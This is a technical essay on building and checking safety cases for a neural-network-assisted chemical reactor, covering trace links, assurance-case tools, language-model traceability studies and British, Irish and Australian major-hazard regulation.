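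Bloomfield and colleagues also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or inadequately supported. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. If 3 out of 60 test batches contained dangerous underestimates, that would rebut a claim that the rate is 1 in 100. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, good test results would be less convincing if the same people chose the training and test batches.

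The team can respond to a defeater by finding more evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. It can also decide that the defeater doesn't apply and record why. A response may reduce the doubt without removing it. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest more tests to compensate for the poor traceability of requirements inside a neural network. The German software research institute fortiss has published a machine-readable version of GSN in which a defeater can challenge any element, including context and assumptions. An engineer could therefore attach the defeater "issue 3 predates the new flow meter" directly to the reference to the system description.

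### An argument for the reactor

Here is a short version of the reactor's safety argument after the company added the feed interlock and gave the trip its own sensor. Each claim is followed by the system description items it relies on and the hazard records it addresses.

- C-1: The reactor is acceptably safe when the operator uses model 2.3 to set the feed rate. (Purpose and authority, operating domain; H-1 to H-4)
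  - C-2: The system description matches the plant. (All items; H-1 to H-4)
  - C-3: The hazard records cover every credible way in which a bad or missing estimate could contribute to a runaway. (Relations, operator tasks; H-1 to H-4)
  - C-4: Dangerous underestimates cause no more than one accident in 100,000 years. (Relations; H-1, H-4)
    - C-5: Within its operating domain, the network makes a dangerous underestimate in no more than 1 batch in 100. (Version and threshold; H-1)
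      - C-6: The training and test batches are representative of the operating domain. (Training data, operating domain; H-1, H-3)
    - C-7: The operator notices at least half of dangerous underestimates. (Operator tasks; H-1)
    - C-8: The feed interlock fails no more than 1 time in 20, independently of the network and the trip. (Feed interlock; H-1 to H-3)
    - C-9: The high-temperature trip has its own sensor and fails no more than 1 time in 100. (High-temperature trip, relations; H-1 to H-4)
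    - C-10: The relief system fails no more than 1 time in 100. (Relief system, relations; H-1 to H-4)
  - C-11: The operator does not rely on the estimate when it is missing, out of date or outside the operating domain. (Monitors, fallback; H-2, H-3)

A British site would also need a claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. AMLAS could provide most of the argument under C-5, including C-6, but its central assumption depends on C-2 and C-3. An engineer could provide evidence for C-2 by walking around the plant with the description and tracing each signal from its instrument.

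The interlock's separate instruments and maintenance records seem to support C-8 well, but a reviewer might ask how technicians calibrate the interlock's flow meter and the one that supplies readings to the network. If they check both meters against the same faulty reference instrument, both could read, for example, 10% low.

The operator adds 500 kilograms of feed, of which 420 react, leaving 80 kilograms unreacted in the vessel. The interlock's meter has recorded only 450 kilograms, so the interlock calculates that 30 remain, far below the level at which it should act. The network's estimate will probably be too low because it also uses the feed flow.

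This is an undercutting defeater for C-8. The interlock could pass every test in its maintenance schedule and still fail together with the network. The company could respond by calibrating the two meters against different instruments. It should add the calibration method to the system description, because a safety claim now depends on it.

### Looking for support

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objects that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and to interpret other evidence in its favour. She argues that engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the published criticisms, along with poor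 guidance on building arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture and weak treatment of uncertainty.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise. The standard example is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which Charles Haddon-Cave examined in The Nimrod Review, his 2009 report on the loss of a Nimrod. The Nimrod Review found that the people who prepared the safety case widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the Ministry of Defence still signed off the work.

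The review supports Leveson's objection, but it also describes a simpler failure. Anyone could have seen that the work was unfinished by counting the open hazards, without needing a better notation or a theory of bias. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention towards what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

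Defeaters answer Leveson more directly, because they make the search for counterarguments part of the method. Some experimental evidence suggests that prompting people to consider the opposite case can help. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies with opposing results. Students normally judged the study they agreed with more favourably, and asking them to be unbiased made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked students whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

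Engineers with a deadline may behave differently from students. They can list many defeaters that are easy to answer and leave out the one that would delay the project. It is also hard to judge whether a search for defeaters has succeeded. In workshops that Bloomfield and colleagues held with experts in 2020, every defeater the participants raised against the requirements argument had a place somewhere in the overall case. Bloomfield and colleagues took this as some assurance that the case's structure was sound. They may be right, but people who study a diagram before brainstorming are also likely to think of problems that fit it.

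Independent reviewers have less reason to favour the author's conclusion, but independence alone is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, and the review found that QinetiQ too had failed to do its job properly. A reviewer of the reactor's safety argument would also need time to read the hazard records and permission to inspect the plant, because they couldn't learn from the argument that technicians use one reference instrument for both flow meters.

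The third common reply is to assess confidence in each claim, and some researchers propose calculating an overall figure. Bloomfield and colleagues regard such calculations as a research topic, and in many situations would rely on a qualitative judgement that the remaining doubts are no longer significant. In 2017, Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed the proposed techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* and showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers. Supporters of the techniques had usually offered an example with a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

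The reactor's argument shows how much such a figure can vary. Suppose the team is 90% confident in each of the ten claims from C-2 to C-11. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all ten claims are true is only about 35%. If the only doubt is that the description may be out of date, which would make all ten claims false, the chance is 90%. To choose between these figures, the team would need to know how its doubts are related, and it may not know about some connections, such as a shared calibration instrument.

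## Recording and checking the links between documents

Each claim in the reactor's safety argument ends with a cross-reference in brackets, such as "(Version and threshold; H-1)". The cross-reference helps a reader find the right entries, but it doesn't show whether an entry defines, limits or supports the claim, or whether someone has changed the entry since the cross-reference was written.

A trace link records the missing information in five parts:

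(source, source version, type, target, target version)

For example, (E-1, issue 1, tests, D-1, version 2.3) means that issue 1 of the batch log E-1 tests version 2.3 of the network D-1. The direction matters because the log depends on the network, not the other way round. Recording the issue and version numbers allows someone to notice later if the log or the network has changed.

An engineer could probably remember the reactor's links for a while, but not those in a large safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites one for an air traffic control system that exceeds 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 supporting documents.

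### Four checks on a graph

Trace links turn the documents into a graph, where each item is a point and each link is an arrow from an item to something it depends on.

| From | Link type | To |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard record | concerns | Description item |
| Safety requirement | controls | Hazard record |
| Safety requirement | applies to | Description item |
| Claim | asserts | Safety requirement |
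| Claim | rests on | Evidence or a smaller claim |
| Evidence | tests | Description item |

A computer can then run four checks without understanding any of the text:

1. Every safety-relevant description item has a hazard record that concerns it, or a written reason for leaving it out of the analysis.
2. Every hazard record names only items that exist, in their current versions.
3. Every safety requirement applies to a part that the system description contains.
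4. Every test result names the model version and operating domain it covers, and both are current.

Here are ten items from the reactor, with two links deliberately broken. The numbers in brackets are the versions that each link names.

| Item | Content | Version | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-1 | The network | 2.3 | |
| D-2 | Operating domain | 2 | |
| D-3 | Thermocouple T-101 | 1 | |
| D-4 | Office copy of the plant data | 1 | None. Left out of the analysis because it is read-only and nobody uses it to run the reactor |
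| H-1 | The estimate is too low | 2 | concerns D-1 (2.3) and D-3 (1) |
| H-3 | Conditions are outside the operating domain | 1 | concerns D-1 (2.3) and D-2 (2) |
| SR-1 | Dangerous underestimates in no more than 1 batch in 100 | 1 | controls H-1 (2); applies to D-1 (2.3) |
| SR-2 | The feed interlock fails no more than 1 time in 20 | 1 | controls H-1 (2) and H-3 (1); applies to D-5 (1) |
| C-5 | The network meets SR-1 within its operating domain | 1 | asserts SR-1 (1); rests on E-1 (1) |
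| E-1 | Log of 299 clean batches | 1 | tests D-1 (2.2) and D-2 (2) |

The table passes checks 1 and 2. Hazard records concern D-1, D-2 and D-3, and D-4 has a reason for its exclusion. Every item that H-1 and H-3 refer to exists in the right version.

Check 3 fails at SR-2 because SR-2 applies to D-5, which is missing from the system description. The company wrote a requirement for the feed interlock and may have installed the interlock, but nobody added it to the description as D-5. Adding D-5 repairs the link but makes check 1 fail, since no hazard record concerns the interlock. This second failure is useful because the interlock must now go to the HAZOP team, who may ask how technicians calibrate its flow meter.

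Check 4 fails at E-1. The log covers 299 clean batches with model 2.2, but the plant now runs model 2.3. Someone who read only the log or only the claim would not notice the problem. The company needs about nine more months of clean batches. It could also replay the recorded measurements through model 2.3, provided the developers didn't train that model on them. This would be weaker evidence, because the operator fed those batches using the old model's estimates.

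The company can run check 4 only if it knows which version of the network it has. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers of large language models may update them without notice. If the reactor's network ran on a supplier's server and could also be updated without notice, nobody at the plant could fill in the version, and the check should fail.

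Links between description items also let a computer find safeguards that protect against the same hazard and share a sensor. If the network and the high-temperature trip had each been given a "reads" link to the sensor that supplies them, this search would have exposed the problem with T-101 before anyone calculated an accident rate. But the search works only if both links use the same identifier. If one points to "T-101" and the other to "reactor temperature, 10-second average", the search will miss the shared sensor.

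### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

Diagrams in the usual argument notations describe evidence in ordinary words, so software can't open the evidence and check it. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard format that lets software do this. A metamodel defines what kinds of item a model may contain and how they may connect. The Object Management Group, a computing standards body, publishes SACM. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) helped to write version 2 and explain it in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*.

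A safety case in SACM consists of three kinds of package. For claim C-5, they would work like this:

- The argument package holds the claim and its status. An engineer can mark it as asserted, assumed, true by definition, still in need of support, or defeated by a counterargument.
- The artifact package holds an entry for the batch log, including where to find the file. It can also record who produced the log and by what technique.
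- The terminology package defines the words in the claim. "Dangerous underestimate" could have one definition that every claim shares.

A term can also point outside the safety case. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the term "H1" in the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated" is stored with the location of the hazard log and a query that retrieves H1's record. If someone deletes the record, the query returns nothing and a tool can flag the claim.

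However, SACM does not standardise how to point to an outside file. Each tool can do it differently, so a company that changes tools may have to rebuild the links between its argument and its evidence.

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, built a SACM tool called ACME and tried it on an underwater vehicle. Each piece of evidence in ACME can carry a small program that tests whether the evidence is still good enough. One program opens a spreadsheet of failure rates for the power supply of a proximity sensor. It adds up the failure rates of the safety-related parts, works out what share of those failures is either harmless or caught by a safety mechanism, and requires more than 90%. The rows in the paper have a total rate of 129 failures per billion hours, of which 8.5 are dangerous and uncaught:

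1 − 8.5/129 ≈ 93%

The spreadsheet passes, but if a replacement inductor failed three times as often as the original, the result would fall to about 89%, and ACME would mark the evidence as failed the next time anyone ran the check. A similar program for the reactor could open the batch log, confirm that every row lists model 2.3, and count the clean batches.

To measure the time saved, Wei and colleagues had three safety engineers with similar experience each develop the same two subsystems, using different tools.

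| Tools | Power supply | Navigation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 minutes | 1,143 minutes |
| General modelling software | 262 minutes | 502 minutes |
| ACME | 87 minutes | 105 minutes |

The engineer working with text documents also couldn't do the last two of the seven steps, which prepare the safety case for checks during operation, because they need a machine-readable model. Only one person used each method, so some of the difference may come from the people. On the power supply, checking the models and evaluating the safety case took 380 minutes by hand and 4 minutes with ACME. Four minutes is plausible for rerunning existing programs, but too short for anyone to consider whether those programs test the right thing.

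Model size shouldn't be a problem for a plant like the reactor. ACME evaluated the largest real collection of models, with 5,689 elements, in about four seconds. It slowed down on an artificial collection of several million elements and ran out of memory on a larger one.

### Building the argument from a design model

Some engineers already describe their systems in a modelling language such as SysML or AADL, which records parts and connections in a form that software can read. Software can then copy facts from the model into the safety argument, so nobody has to retype them.

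Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, in *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (2015), start with an argument pattern, a reusable argument with blanks. Their example is a controller that encrypts messages before they leave a secure network. One claim in the pattern has a blank for the name of a software component, followed by the words "enforces its local policy". A second file, the weaving model, connects each blank to a type of element in the design language. Their program then works in four steps:

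1. It finds the blanks in the pattern.
2. It looks up each blank in the weaving model to learn which type of design element fills it.
3. It fetches every element of that type from the design model.
4. It writes out the argument, repeating a claim where the pattern calls for one per element.

Only two of the controller's four components have to be trustworthy: the one that encrypts message contents and the one that lets routing information through unencrypted. The pattern therefore needs two claims about components. If the designers added another trusted component, the next run would add another claim.

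For the reactor, the pattern might be "[safeguard] fails no more than [target]". If the design model listed the interlock without a target, the claim would have a blank where the target belongs. Hawkins and colleagues consider exposing such gaps one of the main benefits, because many real safety cases are "cartoon arguments", which follow a familiar pattern but contain too little about the actual system.

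The method still produces no claim for a part missing from the design model. It also shifts some of the work to recording the dependencies between the models. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly point out in *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation* that someone has to capture these "explicitly, completely and correctly" before the program can use them. The 2015 study showed that the method works on one small example and left larger industrial systems to future work.

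### Component fault trees with deficiencies

A design model can also supply the structure of the hazard analysis. An ordinary fault tree covers the whole system. In a component fault tree, each part has its own small tree, with points where failures enter and leave. An analyst connects these trees in the same way that the parts are connected in the design model, and software assembles the full tree.

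Like FMEA, these trees suit valves and sensors better than they suit neural networks. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* therefore adds a new kind of event called a deficiency, which combines a weakness with the condition that triggers it. For the reactor, the weakness might be the small number of training examples below 65 °C, and the trigger might be a cool batch.

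Zeller's case study at Siemens uses a small rover that brakes to avoid collisions. Ultrasonic sensors measure distance, a neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and another component combines the results. The two hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. The analysts modelled the rover in Capella, a systems-engineering tool, and attached a tree to each component from the sensors to the actuators. The software could then find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures and deficiencies that lead to a hazard.

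Before the company gave the trip its own sensor, the reactor's cut sets would have included these two:

- The network underestimates during a cool batch, the operator doesn't notice, the trip fails and the relief system fails.
- T-101 freezes as the vessel cools, the operator doesn't notice and the relief system fails.

The trip doesn't appear in the second set. The analyst could find this out without suspecting a shared sensor, just by drawing T-101 once and connecting it to everything that reads it.

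Zeller reports that keeping the trees inside the design model helped system engineers and safety experts communicate, and kept the analysis consistent with the design. The study presents these as lessons learnt and gives no measurements of time saved or hazards found. There is no accepted way yet to assign a probability to a deficiency, so the trees could show which combinations of events would harm the reactor, but the 1 in 100 figure for dangerous underestimates would still have to come from batch tests.

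### Language models that find links and draft arguments

Most plants have years of documents with no trace links, and a language model could read them far faster than an engineer. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, using three public collections of software requirements and code. Links are hard to find in such collections because typically only 1–5% of the possible pairs are real links.

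They measured recall, the share of real links that a method finds, and precision, the share of its proposals that are right. Applying their average rates to a system with 100 real links gives a rough idea of the results:

| Method | Real links found | Real links missed | Wrong links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve files with similar wording, then judge each one | 42 | 58 | 55 |
| One model reads all the code | 81 | 19 | 374 |
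| Two models argue opposite sides and a third decides | 71 | 29 | 219 |

The retrieval method misses links between documents that use different words. In one case, a requirement about tourists' feedback had links to six files, but existing methods of this kind could find only the two with similar vocabulary. The reactor's documents have the same problem because they use two names for the temperature signal.

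Plants also keep much of their information in drawings. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied Japanese industrial requirements in which 42% of the real links involved an image. On the test documents, a text-only method scored 0.114 on F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect result. A method that could also read images scored 0.310, a large improvement but still too poor to use without checking. Much of the remaining error arose before the model judged any links, because the search often failed to find the text that belonged with an image.

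Recording links while writing the documents seems better than recovering them later. *ReqToCode* (2026) notes that recovery methods of every generation work only after the fact. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes language models that generate a design from requirements and record the links as they go. Their links between requirements and the designed system's behaviour matched an expert's exactly, although the expert's set covered only 18 state transitions. Links between requirements and the concepts in them were less reliable, with F1 scores of 0.53 to 0.72.

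Language models can also draft the safety argument. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares arguments by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with arguments people wrote for the same systems. It reports that GPT-4o recovered 75–99% of the human elements in two collections, but its F1 score for the links between them was only 0.18 to 0.50. Both results are hard to interpret. The original drafts contained no links, so the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards. The 75–99% figure may be too high because the published formula pairs elements without requiring a minimum similarity, so a model could score well partly by writing about as many elements as the human did. The average similarity between the texts was very low.

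Language models can also review safety arguments. Yu and colleagues asked four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to do this using established criteria. The models found real problems, but some of their comments were invented and others were too general to be useful. Newer models may well do better on all these tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best current model would perform.

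In the four checks, a wrong link can do more damage than a missing one. If SR-2 has no link to a part, check 3 fails and someone investigates. If a language model links SR-2 to the high-temperature trip because both stop the feed, the check passes and the missing interlock goes unnoticed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies a hazard-analysis tool to itself and lists among the tool's hazards that links to the wrong items can keep reviewers from noticing gaps.

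Banerjee and colleagues instructed their models to err toward wrong links rather than missed ones. That is sensible when a person will review the list, but dangerous if the links go straight into the safety case. A company could mark every machine-made link as "proposed" and exclude it from the checks until a named engineer has read the text at both ends. With the debating models, that engineer would reject about three proposals for each one accepted.

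### False statements with perfect links

Even a correct link can join two false statements. Before the company gave the trip its own sensor, H-1 wrongly described the trip as independent of the network, but the four checks would still have passed.

The programs that check evidence can contain mistakes too. Wei and colleagues describe a rule that examines transitions t4, t5 and t6 in the underwater vehicle's control software, but the code they print looks up t4, t6 and t7. This may only be a slip in the paper, but a similar slip in a real safety case could produce a green tick for the wrong part of the design.

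The best remedy for false links is to have someone choose links at random, read the documents at both ends, and look at the equipment where possible. If 10% of the links are false, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one, because 0.9²⁹ is a little under 0.05. Sampling also gives the people who write links a reason to be careful.

A more practical objection is that links need upkeep. Banerjee and colleagues note that engineers often postpone or skip updates, so links in industrial projects are frequently missing, incomplete or outdated. Outdated links can be worse than none if people trust them. The company can limit the work by recording only the links that the checks need. If the reactor's full safety case had 200 links and each took ten minutes to write and review, the first version would take about 33 hours, or roughly a week for one engineer. That is short compared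 with the nine months of batches behind SR-1.

### A version that needs only a spreadsheet

Most plants keep their records in drawings, Word files and spreadsheets rather than in SACM or AADL. A company can keep those records as they are and needs only one workbook with two sheets to run the four checks.

The "Items" sheet has one row for each description item, hazard record, requirement, claim and piece of evidence. Its columns are the identifier, type, short title, current version, location of the full text or drawing, and, for any item left out of the analysis, the reason. Nobody may reuse an old identifier. The "Links" sheet has the five parts of each link, the approver's name and the date.

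Ordinary lookup and counting formulas can do the rest:

- For each description item, count the "concerns" links that point to it. Turn the row red if there are none and no reason for exclusion.
- For each link, look up both ends on the "Items" sheet. Turn the row red if either is missing or has a different version.
- For each requirement, count its "applies to" links. Turn the row red if there are none.
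- For each test result, count its "tests" links to a model and to an operating domain. Turn the row red if either is missing.

With the ten reactor items, the second formula would turn two rows red: the links from SR-2 to D-5 and from E-1 to model 2.2.

Drawings can stay as they are, because tags such as T-101 already identify the equipment. However, the company should version each item separately instead of using the drawing's revision number. Otherwise, adding a drain valve at the edge of the sheet would turn every link to that drawing red, and people would soon ignore the colour. If the plant later outgrows the workbook, a tool such as ACME can read Excel files directly.

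Someone in a hurry can easily cheat in a spreadsheet by changing "2.2" to "2.3" in the row for E-1. The red highlighting then disappears, although nobody has tested the new model. The approval column at least records who made that decision, and an auditor who opens the batch log will find the old version number on every page.

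## What chemical and offshore regulators require in a safety report or safety case

In Britain, the quantity of dangerous material at a chemical site determines whether its operator must write a safety report, regardless of the technology that controls the material. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) set a lower and an upper threshold for each kind of substance, and operators of upper-tier sites must write a report. The thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely toxic category, and 50 and 200 tonnes for the next. If a site has several dangerous substances, the operator divides the quantity of each by its threshold and adds the results. For example, 12 tonnes of the first category and 90 tonnes of the second would put a site in the upper tier, because 12/20 + 90/200 = 1.05, which is more than 1.

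Only upper-tier operators have to write a safety report. Lower-tier operators write a major accident prevention policy, which HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a web guide for operators, describes as usually short and simple. A company with 19 tonnes of a highly toxic substance would therefore have to explain far less than one with 20 tonnes, even if both ran the same reactor with the same neural network. Both would still have a general duty to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. For risks to people, HSE bases this duty on the ALARP principle.

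COMAH implements the EU's 2012 Seveso III Directive, except for its land-use planning rules, which Britain covers in planning law. The minimum contents of a British safety report closely follow an annex to the directive, so operators in EU countries work from much the same list. The regulator is a "competent authority" made up of HSE and the environment agency for the part of Britain where the site is located, with ONR replacing HSE at nuclear sites.

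### What the report has to demonstrate

Regulation 8, which opens the part of COMAH headed *Safety Reports for Upper Tier Establishments*, gives a safety report five purposes:

- to demonstrate that the operator has put a prevention policy and a safety management system into effect
- to demonstrate that the operator has identified the major accident hazards and possible scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures
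- to demonstrate adequate safety and reliability in the design, construction, operation and maintenance of equipment linked to those hazards
- to demonstrate that an internal emergency plan exists
- to give the authority enough information to decide where new developments near the site can go

A runaway reaction after a bad estimate from the reactor's trained network is a possible major accident scenario, so the operator has to identify it and show that the safeguards against it are sufficient. Whether the network legally counts as "equipment" is debatable but probably matters little.

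Regulation 9 also requires the report to name the organisations that helped to prepare it. It doesn't require the report to name those that supplied the plant's software or trained its models. The report could therefore omit the firm that built the neural network, even though it would have to name a consultant who edited the text.

### The order of Schedule 3

Schedule 3 of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* lists the minimum contents of a safety report.

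| Paragraph | Subject | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Management | The organisation of the site and its safety management system |
| 3 | Surroundings | Location, weather, geology and water; installations that could cause a major accident; neighbouring sites |
| 4 | The establishment | Activities that matter for safety, sources of risk, operating methods, dangerous substances and how they behave |
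| 5 | Accident scenarios | Possible major accidents, their causes and severity; past accidents; equipment used for safety |
| 6 | Limiting the consequences | Detection and protection systems, shut-off valves, emergency organisation and resources |

After the paragraph on management, the requirements follow roughly the same order as the reactor's documents. The operator describes the site and the process, works out what could go wrong, and then describes what would limit the damage. Preventive measures appear earlier, in paragraph 4, next to the sources of risk.

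Some of the wording suits an ML component well. Paragraph 4 requires the conditions under which a major accident could happen, and the operator can explain there what lies outside the network's operating domain. Paragraph 5 requires each scenario's "probability or the conditions under which they might occur". The reactor's operator could give an estimated accident rate, but that rate depends on the mix of batches. Readers would learn more about when an accident is likely from the conditions, such as a cool vessel, a high feed rate and an ageing catalyst.

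Other parts fit less well. The review of past accidents need only cover those with the same substances and processes, so a company could comply without looking at an accident in which operators at a different kind of plant trusted a wrong estimate. Paragraph 4 also requires a description of how substances behave under "foreseeable accidental conditions", but nobody at Moerdijk had foreseen the reaction that caused the explosion, and a list of headings can't correct that kind of mistake.

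### How assessors check the match

The law lists what the report must contain but leaves the regulator to work out how the parts should fit together. Assessors use the Safety Report Assessment Manual for this. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* describes the manual as internal guidance for the competent authority, although operators can also read it. The manual has nine sets of criteria: descriptive, predictive, management, mechanical, electrical and control, process safety, human factors, environmental, and emergency response. The predictive criteria concern the accident scenarios and their risks.

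HSE's *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Safety Report Assessment*, one section of the manual, begins with Criterion 12.1, which requires "a clear link between the measures taken and the major accident hazards described". To meet it, the operator has to describe the team's hazard identification in enough detail for specialists to judge whether it properly covered their own discipline. A mechanical engineer who sees that the team barely discussed pressure vessels should raise this early with the assessor who deals with the scenarios.

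The same section treats equipment as safety-critical if its failure to do its job would significantly increase the risk of a major accident. The reactor's network would meet that definition. But the section's examples are pipes, tanks, relief valves and cooling pumps, which contain dangerous substances or prevent and limit accidents. The network contains no dangerous substances, and the company may regard it as a production aid, so an operator working from the examples could easily leave it out.

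Ireland implements the same directive, and its regulator has published criteria that test the description more directly. The Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017) gives each criterion one to three stars. Failing a one-star criterion is an omission, failing a two-star criterion could be a significant omission, and failing a three-star criterion could be a serious deficiency, which can lead to rejection of the report.

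| Criterion | What the inspector checks | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | The report describes the processes in every installation that could cause a major accident | ** |
| 1.10 | Information about each installation is detailed enough to support the claim that its hazards are under control | * |
| 3.2 | The risk analysis takes human factors into account | ** |
| 3.3 | "All potential major accidents have been identified" | *** |
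| 3.5 | The information used to model the scenarios was appropriate | ** |
| 3.6 | The failure rates and human response times were realistic | ** |

If the reactor's report left out the network, it might fail criterion 1.10, which has one star. If the hazard team had worked from the same description and missed the runaway in H-3, where the catalyst has lost its activity, the report would also fail a three-star criterion. The inspector would have trouble noticing, because neither the network nor the missing scenario would be in the report. An incomplete description is therefore more serious than its single star suggests. The guidance partly allows for this by adding that inappropriate information for modelling scenarios would almost always be a serious deficiency, although criterion 3.5 has only two stars.

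### What inspectors look for in control systems

The reactor's trip and feed interlock are safety instrumented systems (SIS), which use sensors, logic and valves to bring a plant to a safe state. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* covers these systems in more detail ("C&I" stands for control and instrumentation) and requires "a direct link between the SIS and the hazard being protected against". The report should also list all safety-related control functions, each with a unique identifier, and give evidence that the operator has allocated safety functions to suitable protection layers.

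The identifiers could have shown that thermocouple T-101 was shared if the network's description had used the same name for it. But the guidance requires the network to be on the list only if it counts as a safety-related control function.

If a report describes no safety instrumented systems, the assessor has to establish whether the site doesn't need them, has them but forgot to mention them, or needs them and doesn't have them. This is a sensible way to treat an omission, and HSE could easily extend it to learned models. The guidance currently has no question about whether a plant uses a learned model, so an assessor probably wouldn't question a report that left one out.

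Sampling makes this more likely, because operators have to attach paperwork only for representative safety systems. They might choose the system with the highest integrity level, one on the most hazardous process, or one used often across the site. The company running the reactor could choose its high-temperature trip and supply impressive test records. HSE's *COMAH Safety reports* says that assessors work from "prima facie evidence", which supports a demonstration unless something contradicts it. For control systems, this means samples of the documents that good engineering practice normally produces. The trip's records would be good evidence about the trip, but an assessor would have no particular reason to ask about the estimate on the operator's screen.

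Two other pieces of HSE guidance give an assessor better grounds for asking about the network. *Control systems* lists giving operators information about the plant as a function of a control system, so the network plausibly belongs in one even though it can't move a valve. *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)* includes a criterion on whether the design of systems that need human interaction can "take into account the needs of the user and be reliable". An assessor could use this to ask how the operator would recognise a bad estimate.

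In June 2007, HSE added a warning to its introduction to that technical guidance, saying that the guidance had not been updated since COMAH began in 1999. HSE recommends using it only as an aide-mémoire. The criteria about control systems and users still make sense, but some of the documents they refer to may be out of date.

### Conclusions onshore, acceptance offshore

The operator of a new upper-tier site must send the authority its safety report before construction and again before operation, and can't start either until the authority has examined the report and sent its conclusions. Under COMAH, receiving these conclusions is not quite the same as getting permission, because the authority can still stop the plant if they are critical, and must if there is evidence that the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. In Ireland, by contrast, the Health and Safety Authority's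 guidance requires a positive conclusion and permission before the operator can begin.

Under Britain's offshore safety case regulations of 2015, an oil or gas installation can't operate until the competent authority has accepted its safety case. The duty holder has to demonstrate that it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and arranged to control them. It also has to show that its management system is adequate, including its arrangements for audits and contractors.

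These regulations are more directly relevant to AI than COMAH is, because they explicitly include computer programs among the safety-critical parts of an installation. A program counts if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if one of its purposes is to prevent or limit such an accident. Independent, competent people must check that these parts are suitable and remain in good condition.

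Suppose an offshore platform used a neural network to estimate the liquid level in a separator, the vessel that splits the fluid from a well into oil, gas and water. If an underestimate could send liquid into the gas compressor and cause a large gas release, the network would be safety-critical, even if it only advised an operator. The law would then require an independent verifier to assess it, which would at least involve someone outside the project. But a verifier who normally checks valves and fire pumps would find this difficult, because they would face the same problems with training data and test coverage as the reactor's developers.

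Australia's offshore safety regulations divide a safety case into three parts, which the operator submits together for acceptance by the national regulator, NOPSEMA:

| Part | What it covers | Where the separator's network would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Facility description | Layout, activities and control measures | The network, its instruments and its operating domain |
| Formal safety assessment | Hazards that could cause a major accident, their likelihood and consequences, and the controls needed to make the risk ALARP | Dangerous underestimates and the safeguards against them |
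| Safety management system | How the operator keeps finding hazards and controlling risks | Operator training and approval of new model versions |

The facility description has to include the control measures that the safety assessment identified, so the operator has to go back and add them after the assessment, as the reactor's company did with its interlock. COMAH requires similar information, but Australia's three named parts make the relationship between the description and the assessment easier to see.

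### Does any of this law mention AI?

COMAH's regulations on safety reports don't mention AI, and Schedule 3 mentions neither AI nor software. The British and Australian offshore regulations don't seem to mention AI either, although the British definition of safety-critical parts covers computer programs.

HSE applies the existing goal-setting law to AI. According to its page on regulating AI, companies must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including its cyber security, and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery. It aims for AI risk to become "no longer novel", so that companies manage it like any other risk.

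Goal-setting law should stay current for longer than a regulation that listed acceptable kinds of neural network, which would probably be obsolete within a year or two. HSE's ageing technical guidance shows how hard it is to keep even ordinary engineering references up to date. Goal-setting law also prevents a company from arguing that its new technology falls outside the rules, because the operator has to account for any learned model that could contribute to a major accident, even if such models were unknown when Parliament passed the law.

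The weakness of a goal is that operators can't tell from it when their evidence is good enough. For conventional safety systems, HSE recognises IEC 61511 as good practice. Under its control guidance, a company has shown that it maintains these systems properly if it claims to follow the standard and can include documents to prove it. The company and the assessor can then argue about specific clauses. They have no comparable standard for the reactor's network, so an assessor who finds 299 clean batches unconvincing may struggle to explain what would be enough. HSE accepts that benchmarks for AI are still developing and is helping to write international standards.

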